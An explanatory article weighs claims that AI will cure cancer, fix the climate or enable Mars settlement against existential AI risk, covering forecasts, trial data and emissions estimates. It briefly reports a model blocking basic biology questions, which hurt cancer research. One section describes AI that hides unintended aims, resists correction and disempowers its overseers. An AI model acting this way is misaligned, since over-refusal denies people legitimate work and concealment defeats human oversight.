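# Curing cancer, fixing the climate, settling Mars: how grand goals for technology are weighed against AI risk

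## What are the grand goals, and why is AI risk set against them?

Several leaders of the largest AI and space companies justify their work by saying it will one day end disease, repair the climate and let humans settle beyond Earth. Many researchers, and some of those same executives, think the most advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. The debate over how to weigh these benefits against the danger draws on medicine, energy, space engineering, economics and moral philosophy. In practice, it mainly concerns how fast companies should develop AI and what investors and governments should fund in the meantime.

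### The goals in their proponents' words

Demis Hassabis runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and won a Nobel Prize for work on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. When he founded DeepMind in 2010, he told investors that he would first solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Medicine is one of his main goals. In April 2025 CBS News, in *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, reported his belief that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. Two days after the broadcast he was less specific, posting that AI might help "perhaps one day even solve all disease", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*. The difference matters because a cure ten years away gives a much stronger reason for speed than a cure at some unknown date. Hassabis also runs a drug-discovery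 company, Isomorphic Labs. He told Fortune, for *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), that it had about 17 drug programmes, with some cancer drugs in pre-clinical testing, the stage before trials in people.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, set out the broadest version of these goals in his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age". He listed "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all of physics" as triumphs that would eventually become commonplace (quoted in Capital Brief). He said this would happen incrementally and gave no date. He was more confident about the technology, writing, "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." Axios, in *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), contrasted that confidence with the systems of the day, which still made things up and behaved unpredictably. In a later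 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman predicted that intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant in the 2030s.

Elon Musk wants to settle Mars, which his company SpaceX presents as insurance against extinction. In the prospectus for its 2026 stock-market listing, SpaceX argued that confinement to one planet "exposes humanity to existential threats" and wrote, "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs." It also called reliance on one planet "a single point of failure", in a passage quoted in City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions*. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk's proposed pay package in SpaceX's IPO filing*, found that Musk receives a billion additional shares only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and a permanent colony on Mars has at least a million inhabitants.

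In February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to first building a city on the Moon, which he said was possible in under ten years, "whereas Mars would take 20+ years", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026). He still planned to start a Mars city within about five to seven years, according to Fox 5 New York's *Musk says SpaceX shifting focus to 'self-growing city' on moon*, but he said the priority was "securing the future of civilization" and the Moon was the faster way to do that.

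### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes it in more economic terms, as AI that can compete with people on almost all cognitive tasks, or at least on the most valuable ones, such as scientific research and running a business. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

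Usage varies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) deliberately does not distinguish between the two. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, instead uses the term "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* to mean, among other things, a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Readers who see the claim that "AI will cure cancer" therefore have to ask which AI the speaker means, because AlphaFold and a superintelligence carry very different risks.

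An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This includes a future in which people survive but machines, or a small group of humans who command them, hold power permanently. The catastrophe probability, informally "P(doom)", is the chance that building or deploying superintelligence ends in existential disaster. This probability is conditional, so someone who doubts that anyone will build superintelligence this century can still think it would be very dangerous if built.

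### Why advanced AI could be catastrophic

The central worry arises because developers train AI models on vast amounts of data and do not write their behaviour line by line. Hassabis told CBS News that developers have theories about which capabilities will appear, but that training can produce new ones nobody programmed. Aims may emerge the same way, so a system that plans and acts by itself could end up pursuing something its makers did not intend. If it were more capable than its overseers, it could conceal this and resist correction. 80,000 Hours argues that scale would make the problem worse. Once an AI can replace a human engineer, companies might run thousands to hundreds of millions of copies at once. If those copies take over AI research, each generation could build a better one, perhaps faster than people can check the results. By then, businesses and governments may also have placed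 AI in crucial roles, which would give it the means to disempower them.

People are the other source of danger. A small group could use AI to take power and keep it, and malicious users could design biological weapons or mount cyberattacks with systems well short of AGI. Competition makes both problems harder to manage. In an interview at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said AI companies face a prisoners' dilemma, in which every company would prefer a careful industry but any company that takes more time over safety loses ground to a rival that does not. The full argument for AI risk has many steps, and nobody has seen the whole sequence happen. Its parts don't all depend on each other, though, so a reader who finds runaway self-improvement far-fetched may still accept the danger from misuse.

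Current systems partly support the early steps. In mid-2023, the best models did little better than guessing on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. Since early 2025, many have outscored human experts, according to 80,000 Hours. AI agents now complete long tasks with ordinary computer tools, and Anthropic built one of its products in under two weeks by having its own coding agent write most of the code. In spring 2025, Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years. In the later Stanford interview, he expected it in about 2030, give or take a year.

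Published estimates of the danger range from well under one per cent to near certainty. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, with results published in 2023, the median "superforecaster" (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023; the median answer, published in January 2024, was 5% for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at about one in ten. Bostrom describes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as regarding the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom.

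These estimates are not directly comparable. The tournament figures cover only extinction and include the possibility that nobody builds dangerous AI before 2100, so they should be lower than a catastrophe probability as defined above. The tournament also closed before ChatGPT was released. Even allowing for these differences, the estimates disagree widely, and there are no past cases of superintelligence to check them against. They are best read as informed judgments, and a policy that makes sense only at one exact value is poorly supported.

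### Four ways a goal can bear on the risk

A grand goal can be a reason to hurry. Suppose a patient has two years to live and only superintelligence could provide a cure. With a three-year pause in AI development, that patient would die. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, who rejects this argument, calls the idea behind it an "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster progress would have saved. The argument depends on assuming that advanced AI would deliver the cure soon and that no slower or safer route would do as well. Amodei makes the first assumption when he forecasts up to a century of biological progress in five to ten years.

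The second assumption fails if the goal can be reached by safer means. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, gave an example in an interview with Harris. Scientists train a model on compounds whose effects in people are known, and use it to predict whether a new drug is likely to be toxic. This is tool AI, built for a bounded task and used under human direction. It needs no general autonomy, and it could keep improving even if work on superintelligence paused. An obvious objection is that such tools cover only single steps. Hassabis himself told Fortune that knowing a protein's structure is only one small part of finding a drug. The urgency of the cancer argument therefore depends on whether enough narrow tools can add up to a cure, which is a question about biology and medicine.

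Some grand goals might offer protection against AI risk. A self-sufficient town on Mars would carry on if an asteroid struck Earth, but to protect against AI it would also have to survive a hostile superintelligence, which is much harder. Bostrom argues that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably does what people intend, could itself help humanity avoid wars and counter new biological weapons, which implies that a world without it is also unsafe.

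Other goals can wait until AI is safe. The clearest example is Altman's "discovery of all of physics." The laws of physics will be the same in a hundred years, and few people die because some of them are still unknown. Waiting would also leave curiosity unsatisfied for longer and delay useful inventions, but people could still reach the goal later, which would be impossible if humanity went extinct.

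A goal can have more than one of these relations to AI risk. Supporters of a Mars settlement may call it protection, while a critic may see it as a project for the century after AI is under control. Climate is harder to place because the damage accumulates while people wait. Hassabis said at Stanford that he would be much more worried about climate, energy and disease if he did not think something like AI was coming. That is an argument for having AI at some point, but how soon it is needed depends on what people can do about those problems without it.

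### Conflict over time and the cost of delay

Speed and caution conflict even when money is not a constraint. In an interview that McDowell published, Hassabis said that, if he could have chosen, AGI would have been built in a research facility like CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, where the best scientists could test each step. AGI would then arrive perhaps ten years later. Meanwhile, researchers would use parts of the work to build specialised systems, "more AlphaFolds", and cure diseases with them. He did not think the wait would have meant giving up the benefits.

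Critics of such a wait point to the deaths and lost benefits that occur because a technology arrives later. For example, if a new heart drug would prevent 100 deaths a month, six more months of testing would lead to 600 deaths. But if there is a 10% chance that the drug has a hidden fault that would kill 10,000 patients before doctors noticed, and the extra tests would find it, testing prevents 1,000 deaths on average and the delay is justified. If the chance is only 5%, testing prevents 500 deaths on average, fewer than the delay causes, so doctors should release the drug at once. The break-even point is 6%. The delay causes 600 deaths in each case, so whether it is justified depends on how much risk it removes.

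Bostrom applies the same reasoning to AI by comparing humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient faces a small daily risk of death that adds up over time. Surgery carries a high immediate risk but, if it succeeds, gives the patient many more years in better health. The patient may also gain by waiting for a more skilful surgeon. In humanity's case, the untreated condition is disease, ageing and other causes of death, which Bostrom says kill 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year. On that basis, he builds formal models of the best time to launch AI.

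The daily figure counts deaths from all causes, so it is an upper limit on the lives an earlier arrival could save. Reaching that limit would require superintelligence to prevent every death from its first day. By Harris's figure, cancer causes almost 10 million deaths a year, around a sixth of the total. The analogy with surgery is also imperfect, because a patient risks only one life and can refuse the operation, while launching a superintelligence would risk everyone's life, including the lives of people who would have refused.

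### Conflict over resources

Grand goals also compete with AI for money, talent and computing power. Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that companies were set to put more than $540 billion into building superintelligence and its infrastructure in 2026, against $7.2 billion for the National Cancer Institute, the main public funder of cancer research in the United States. That ratio, about 75 to 1, overstates the direct competition, because the first figure is largely private investment in data centres that will also run ordinary commercial services, and the second is one agency's budget. Investors who left AI would not automatically move to cancer research. Her stronger evidence is that venture funding for new biotechnology was at a ten-year low while money poured into AI, although this alone does not prove that one caused the other.

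She also applies the argument about delay to the people who usually make it. People with cancer are dying now, and a society that neglects laboratories, data collection and clinical research while it waits for a superintelligent AI to find a cure also causes delay.

The two conflicts call for different remedies. Pausing the training of the most advanced models would slow AI but wouldn't fund clinical trials, while more money for cancer research would help patients without making AI safer. Moving computing power from the race for AGI to specialised medical models might address both conflicts, by speeding up medicine while slowing AGI.

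SpaceX now funds both Musk's Mars goal and his AI work, having absorbed his AI firm, xAI, in February 2026. Roytburg describes the plan as a loop. Income from rocket launches and from Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, subsidises the AI, which is meant to run the robots that would build a Mars settlement, because Mars is too far from Earth for live remote control. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI division spent $7.7 billion on capital equipment, mostly chips, and had an operating loss of $2.5 billion. SpaceX claims a $28.5 trillion market for its technologies and assigns $26.5 trillion of it to AI.

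## How much sooner could advanced AI cure cancer?

Dario Amodei, who did research in biology and neuroscience before moving into AI, has made the most detailed argument that AI could defeat cancer within years. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He called his forecasts guesses and expected many details to prove wrong, but he explained his reasoning, so readers can check how AI is supposed to save those decades.

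### Amodei's argument

Amodei counts the five to ten years from the arrival of "powerful AI". He means a model that can out-think a Nobel Prize winner, use a computer as a remote worker does, work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and direct robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners could run millions of copies at once, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

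Amodei then asks how much all that intelligence would help. Extra intelligence does little for a project that is short of something else, just as hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes. Experiments on cells and animals take time because cells and animals grow at their own speed. The data may not exist, or the system may be too chaotic to predict. Laws and people's habits slow things down, and nobody can get around the laws of physics. In biology, he thinks the main obstacles are slow experiments, poor data and the complexity of living things, with regulation becoming important once human trials begin.

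Amodei still expects a tenfold speed-up because he thinks a few discoveries drive most progress. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. Examples include CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells, reprogram them to attack the cancer and put them back.

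In his view such discoveries depend mainly on talent. The same few people often make several of them, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so large numbers of AIs could pursue many at once. They would do a biologist's whole job, including proposing experiments, running them through robots or human assistants and inventing new methods. He doubts that a hundredfold speed-up is possible, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum time.

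The weakest step in Amodei's argument is the one from discoveries to progress. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress and AI makes them ten times faster, while the other half continues at its old pace. Overall progress would then be 5.5 times as fast, so ten years would bring 55 years' worth. Amodei gets to 100 years' worth by assuming that nearly everything else in medicine follows from the big discoveries. The rest does follow, but often slowly. Scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators first approved a treatment that uses it in late 2023. His evidence about talent can also be read another way. The same people may keep making discoveries because they have the best laboratories and the most money, and once somebody has made a discovery, it is easy to see that it could have come sooner.

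Amodei thinks cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more. He points out that death rates have fallen about 2% a year for decades, so human scientists were already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 87% in a hundred years, which is most of the way, but a 95% drop would take almost 150 years. The long-run decline in the United States has been slower. Shimabukuro (2026) cites American Cancer Society figures that put the death rate 34% below its 1991 peak, which works out at a little over 1% a year. Part of that decline came from people giving up smoking, which faster laboratory research would not have sped up.

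### From an essay to a share offering

In July 2026, Amodei told STAT, a medical news outlet, that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He cited the limits of current models, researchers' ability to use them, and the infrastructure around research.

In August Amodei wrote on X that saying AI will cure cancer had become a cliché and that most people thought it deceptive. In a passage that a user quoted on Hacker News, he added that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. He still repeated the forecast of five to ten years, and he had a personal reason to care about speed. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* reported that his father died of hepatitis C a few years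 before drugs arrived that cure about 95% of patients.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic released a video for investors before its stock-market listing. In it Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as Constantin reported in *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer* (2026). Anthropic's seven founders were more careful in their letter to investors. They wrote that AI would speed up medicine, "potentially curing" such diseases.

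The date had hardly moved. In October 2024 Amodei thought his list of medical advances might be complete in 7 to 12 years if powerful AI came early, which means by late 2036. Less than a decade from November 2026 gives the same limit. But the sentence in the video left out the condition that AI be built on an aggressive timetable, and the essay's allowance that some rare, difficult cancers might persist. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, Patel described him as thinking that a country of geniuses was still a few years away. If it arrives in 2029, that would leave about seven years to develop, test and approve cures for four large groups of diseases.

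Amodei also made the November claim while his company was selling shares. It planned to offer 825 million at $70 to $78 each, according to Financial Express' *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'*. That would total roughly $58 billion to $64 billion. The sale doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it is a reason to judge him by the essay, where he gave his reasoning.

### The reply from medicine

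Karl Lauterbach, a physician and former German health minister, answered that AI can help treat cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness but that curing them all in ten years is impossible. According to Guzmán's *CEO de Anthropic lanza ambiciosa predicción*, he said it was unclear whether people like Amodei knew so little about medicine or were deliberately misleading the public. Constantin noted that Business Insider gathered further objections from doctors and a biotechnology executive.

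Dave Ricks, the head of the drug maker Eli Lilly, gave more specific reasons for doubt. He said the outcome would be amazing but was unlikely. Most of biology is still unmapped, he wrote, and "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent" (Kalinic, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*), meaning that trials in people take longest and so set the pace for everything else. Earlier in the year he had called AI "not particularly good" at solving problems in biology or chemistry (Angelo, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*, 2026).

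Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called the timelines "complete BS". According to Kalinic, Leiden said that Vertex had tested about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds and that none had produced a working drug on its own. Vertex would profit from a faster method, which makes his criticism somewhat more credible. But most compounds fail whether people or AI choose them, and it is hard to tell how badly the AI did without knowing how many drugs human chemists would have found among the same 10,000. Leiden was also judging existing tools, while Amodei's forecast depends on a system nobody has built yet.

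### Why a cure for cancer is many problems

Cancer is more than 200 diseases, according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*. Cells multiply when they shouldn't in all of them, but the causes and weak points differ. Two patients with the same diagnosis can have tumours with different mutations, and even cells within one tumour differ. Progress has been uneven as a result. CAR-T therapy has largely cured some kinds of leukaemia, but five-year survival for oesophageal cancer has risen little. Emilia Javorsky, the physician at the Future of Life Institute, writes in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) that the rate was about 20% when her father was diagnosed with the disease. Fourteen years later, it was 21.9%.

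Tumours also change during treatment. A tumour about a centimetre across contains very roughly a billion cells. Suppose one cell in ten million carries a mutation that protects it from a given drug. The tumour would hold about 100 resistant cells before the first dose. The drug would kill the rest and the scan would look clear, but the survivors would grow back into a tumour that no longer responds to the drug.

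Adding a second drug that kills cells in a different way makes resistance to treatment much less likely. If one cell in ten million resists each drug, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one in a hundred trillion resists both. A tumour of a billion cells will almost certainly contain no such cell. This is one reason doctors combine drugs. There are far more possible combinations than anyone could test, so AI could help choose which ones to try. But side effects add up, one mutation can sometimes protect against both drugs, and doctors still have to test the chosen combination in patients.

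Poor data makes that choice harder. In the American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI* (2025), a researcher named Sidhom explained how his team had trained a language model on the genetic sequences of thousands of tumours to learn which mutations work together. The sequences came from two large collections, TCGA and GENIE. Turbine, a company that applies AI to cancer drugs, started with the same collections to try to predict how patients would respond to treatment, using 12,000 samples from TCGA and 200,000 from GENIE, according to its *The Patient Puzzle*.

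Most of those samples had no record of how the patient had responded. Some came from early tumours that surgeons had removed, so nobody could tell whether the drug had been necessary. Doctors had taken others after treatment, when the tumour had already changed. About 800 usable cases remained from TCGA and 3,000 from GENIE, less than 2% of the original total. This is one company's account of one task, but it explains how a field with huge databases can still lack the data it needs.

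Fidji Simo, co-founder of the health-data company ChronicleBio, agrees that a lack of the right data is often the main bottleneck, which limits how much speeding up the other steps can achieve. According to Webull's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment*, she is still hopeful about cancer because decades of investment have produced more data on it than on most chronic diseases.

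### Javorsky's and Pierson's objections

Javorsky, who has run clinical trials and co-founded start-ups, thinks medicine is held back by missing data, biological complexity, regulation and badly aligned incentives. In her view, AI companies wrongly assume that it is short of intelligence, when it already has more brilliant scientists than it can use. Intelligence produces results quickly in chess, she argues, where the rules are complete and the outcome is clear. In medicine the result may take years to appear, and a trial can't go faster than the disease progresses in people.

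As evidence, Javorsky cites estimates that medical knowledge was doubling every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, and says this growth did little to reduce cancer deaths or increase the number of new drugs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the volume of medical information is a poor measure of understanding, and very little of it is comparable to the discovery of CRISPR. US cancer death rates have also fallen by a third since 1991. Her argument about trials is stronger, because it would hold however clever the AI was. Amodei accepts that experiments and trials take time, so they disagree mainly about how much of the delay AI could avoid.

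In an interview in AI Nexus Daily's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), she proposed spending the money instead on expanding the AI tools that already help in oncology, on the most promising areas of cancer biology, and on removing institutional obstacles.

In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, a June 2026 essay in The Atlantic, Emma Pierson hoped for delays in the creation of superhuman AI. Pierson is a professor of AI, and Amodei was her mentor when she was a student at Stanford. Yet she has more reason than most to want a quick cure, because she carries a mutation that raises her risk of breast cancer to one in four by the age of 40. At 35, she had surgery to remove her ovaries.

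Pierson is certain that AI will contribute to a cure, but she does not expect one soon enough to bet her life on it. AI does best where it can generate endless data and experiment freely, which researchers can't ethically do with patients. They also haven't made full use of existing AI, such as AlphaFold and the systems that match radiologists at reading many kinds of scan. Most AI experts in a survey she advised expected slower progress than the heads of AI laboratories do.

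Pierson writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if cancer cures were its only result. She objects to what else such systems could do before institutions are ready. In her example, Anthropic feared that people would use its model Fable 5 to develop biological weapons, so the company at first blocked most basic questions about biology. That made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than earlier, weaker models. A few days later, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, Anthropic shut it down. Much of the knowledge that helps a cancer researcher would also help someone building a weapon, so patients lose some of the benefit until developers can separate the two uses.

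### What the optimists answer

Supporters of the forecast accept that trials are slow, but Amodei argues that much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need a very large trial to distinguish such a small effect from chance. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many.

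History offers some support. Imatinib, a pill for one form of leukaemia, worked in almost all of the early patients who took an adequate dose, and US regulators approved it in 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines against COVID in about nine months, and Amodei thinks two months might have been enough. But the vaccines were easier to test, because so many people were catching COVID that researchers could compare infections within months. Cancer researchers often have to wait for tumours to grow or patients to die. Amodei is most excited about drugs that stop a cancer at its earliest stage, but these would take the longest to test, because researchers might have to follow healthy people for years to see whether fewer of them fell ill.

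Some delays have little to do with biology. Anthony Letai, director of the National Cancer Institute, thinks cancer trials shouldn't take 150 days to start, according to The Cancer Letter. In October 2025 the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, named the first nine winners of vouchers for a review intended to take one to two months, STAT's *Breaking News* (2025) reported. A standard review takes about ten months. Anthropic's founders claim that their AI can cut the time needed to write a trial report from months to minutes. If a drug company saved four months starting the trial, eight on the review and two on the report, patients would get the drug 14 months sooner. Most of those savings would come from changing the rules, which doesn't require advanced AI.

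AI could also pick better drugs to test. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, found that only about one in twenty cancer drugs that entered trials between 2011 and 2020 won approval. Companies therefore test about 20 drugs for each one that succeeds, and would need to test only ten if AI doubled the success rate. When companies test drugs at the same time, testing fewer saves money and spares patients from useless treatments, but it doesn't make any trial shorter. It saves years when researchers have to wait for one drug to fail before they know what to try next.

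Doctors could also make better use of the drugs they have. The cancer researcher Trey Ideker told Fortune (2025) that he expects AI to match every patient to the best existing treatment by 2030. He thinks patients whose tumours resist every existing drug will need a new one designed in real time. He would bet against that happening by 2030.

### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

New drugs go through three phases of testing in people. Phase I mainly tests safety, phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III compares it with a placebo or the usual treatment in a large group. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) examined the record of biotechnology companies built around AI. Of the 24 drugs that had completed phase I, 21 (88%) succeeded, compared with an industry average of roughly 40% to 65%. Of the ten that had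 completed phase II, four succeeded, which is about the normal rate.

The phase I result suggests that AI is good at finding molecules that behave well in the body. If later phases went no worse than usual, the higher phase I success rate would raise a drug's overall chance of approval by more than a third. The phase II result matters more for a cure, because that is where researchers find out whether they were right about the disease. The AI-designed drugs had no clear advantage in that phase, but with only ten drugs, a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74% would fit the data.

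The leading examples of drugs developed with AI are mostly for diseases other than cancer. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target in the body and to design a drug, rentosertib, for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial that the company and its collaborators published in Nature Medicine in 2025, 71 patients took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 on placebo. The trial mainly tested safety and had only about 18 patients in each group, so a larger trial has to confirm the benefit.

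Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has gone further. Its designers combined simulations of molecular physics with machine learning, and in December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that it had succeeded in two phase III trials. Relay Therapeutics used a similar mix of methods to design a breast cancer drug, RLY-2608, and took it into phase III in 2025. Both drugs act on proteins that approved drugs already targeted. They are evidence that computers can help chemists design better molecules, which is a much smaller achievement than working out what drives an untreatable cancer.

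Some AI drug projects have failed. In May 2025 Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, dropped a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. The companies that make the boldest forecasts are at an earlier stage. According to Kalinic, Anthropic, for example, said in October 2026 that it had begun its own drug discovery.

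### What faster discovery would save: an illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that discovering a drug takes 5 years and that trials and review take another 7, for a total of 12. If AI makes discovery ten times faster and changes nothing else, discovery takes half a year and the total falls to 7.5 years, which makes the whole process only 1.6 times faster. In general, if discovery takes D years, trials and review take C years, and AI speeds up discovery by a factor of s, the total is D/s + C. However large s becomes, the total never falls below C, which is 7 years in this example.

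| Illustrative case | Discovery (years) | Trials and review (years) | Total (years) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 5 | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1.7 |
| Trials and review take 3 years, as with imatinib | 5 | 3 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Both discovery and trials faster | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Discovery ten times faster, trials take 1 year | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 8 |

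Shortening trials to imatinib's pace saves 4 years, nearly as much as the 4.5 saved by making discovery ten times faster. The one-year trials in the last case are close to the delay of about a year per drug that Amodei describes. Trials may take longer than the 7 years assumed here. OpenAI puts their average length at nearly 7.5 years, and one critic of the November video, whom Kalinic quotes, calculated a mean of 14 years from first human test to approval for the 20 most recently approved drugs. With 5 years of discovery and 14 of trials, making discovery ten times faster would only cut the total from 19 years to 14.5.

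The calculation also assumes that the first drug works. Because tumours evolve, a cure might take three rounds, with researchers designing each new drug after seeing how the last one failed. At 7.5 years per round, that would take 22.5 years. To fit three rounds into Amodei's ten years, trials and review would have to take less than three years each time. Researchers could save some time by starting the next drug before the previous one completes its trials. Running many projects side by side would produce more drugs but would not bring the first one any sooner.

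We can use the same figures to estimate how much a pause in AI development would delay the drug. If powerful AI arrives d years after work on the drug begins, and human scientists keep working in the meantime, the total is 7.5 + 0.9d years for any d up to 5. A three-year pause would delay the drug by 2.7 years. Any pause of five years or more would delay it by 4.5 years, because human scientists would have finished the discovery stage by then. If the drug were already in trials when the pause began, the pause would not delay it, unless AI would also have shortened the trials.

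## Could AI fix the climate, and is climate the greater danger?

Unlike cancer, climate change gets worse the longer people wait for a solution, because much of the carbon dioxide we emit stays in the air for centuries and each year's emissions add to the warming. Anyone who wants to rely on AI to fix the climate therefore has to explain how much it can do and how soon.

Supporters make three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, and the economist Nicholas Stern argue that existing AI could cut emissions by making grids, vehicles and factories more efficient. Altman and Hassabis expect more advanced AI to help invent new energy technology. The third claim is that climate action should wait for AI, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, comes closest to making it. In October 2024 he said he would rather bet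 on AI solving the problem than constrain AI.

### What existing AI could save

In its April 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated the effect of businesses and households widely adopting existing AI applications. Better control of heating and cooling, for example, can save around 10% of a building's energy, and better routes and driving can make vehicles 5% to 10% more efficient. Together, such applications would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*. That is about 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated": IEA report* (2025), and the IEA called it "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change". The estimate excludes any breakthroughs AI might bring. It also assumes wide adoption, and the IEA warned that nothing currently ensures this, so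 the real effect could be marginal.

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimated a much larger figure from only three sectors: electricity, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles. They rated low-carbon products on price, appeal and ease of access, first without AI and then with it. They converted the ratings into market shares for 2035 using the S-shaped adoption curves of similar technologies, and added the efficiency gains they expected from AI. The estimated savings were 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035, a measure that includes other greenhouse gases such as methane.

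Most of that total depends on two assumptions. The first, which accounts for 1.8 billion tonnes, is that AI could raise the output of solar panels and wind turbines by up to 20%. AI can't increase the wind or sunlight, so the extra power would have to come from equipment that stands idle or from electricity that grids now waste. If a grid wastes 5% of its wind power, eliminating that waste would raise useful output by only about 5%.

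The second is that AI would make meat and dairy substitutes tastier and, in the most ambitious case, as cheap as the originals. The substitutes would then reach 27% to 50% of the market, compared with 8% to 14% without AI, and cut emissions by up to 3 billion tonnes. This is largely a forecast of what people will choose to eat. Stern and his co-authors criticise earlier estimates by Microsoft and Google because the companies sell AI and did not disclose their full methods, but Stern's team has not made its own underlying data public either.

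### What AI adds to emissions

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, around 3% of world demand, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but total use keeps rising because more people use AI and ask more of it. A multi-step task done by an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

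The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035. IEA analysts wrote in RiEnergia that they could reach 500 million in a faster-growth case. These figures cover all data-centre work, including services unrelated to AI. Subtracting them from the 1.4 billion tonnes of possible cuts leaves a net cut of roughly 0.9 to 1.05 billion. Stern and colleagues put emissions from data centres and AI higher, at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, so their net cut is between 1.6 and 5 billion.

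Both estimates leave out rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper. Suppose AI lets a haulage firm move each load with 10% less fuel. If lower prices lead customers to ship 11% more goods, the firm uses about as much fuel as before. In general, an efficiency gain of η saves energy only if activity grows by less than η/(1 − η).

*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to the United States. It estimates that full adoption of AI would cut energy use slightly in commercial buildings but raise it in industry and freight. The net increase would be more than three times what US data centres used in 2023, with a 90% range from slightly less than the data centres' use to about seven times as much. Nobody has measured rebound from AI in these sectors, so the estimate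 relies on rebound figures for older technologies. AI could also make fossil fuels cheaper to extract, a danger that *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) describes for oil and gas.

Economic growth from AI could matter more for energy demand than data centres. The IEA estimates that this growth would raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. In the same report, it estimates that proven uses of AI could save 3% of the energy that final users consume. The two percentages are shares of slightly different totals, but growth could cancel most or all of the saving.

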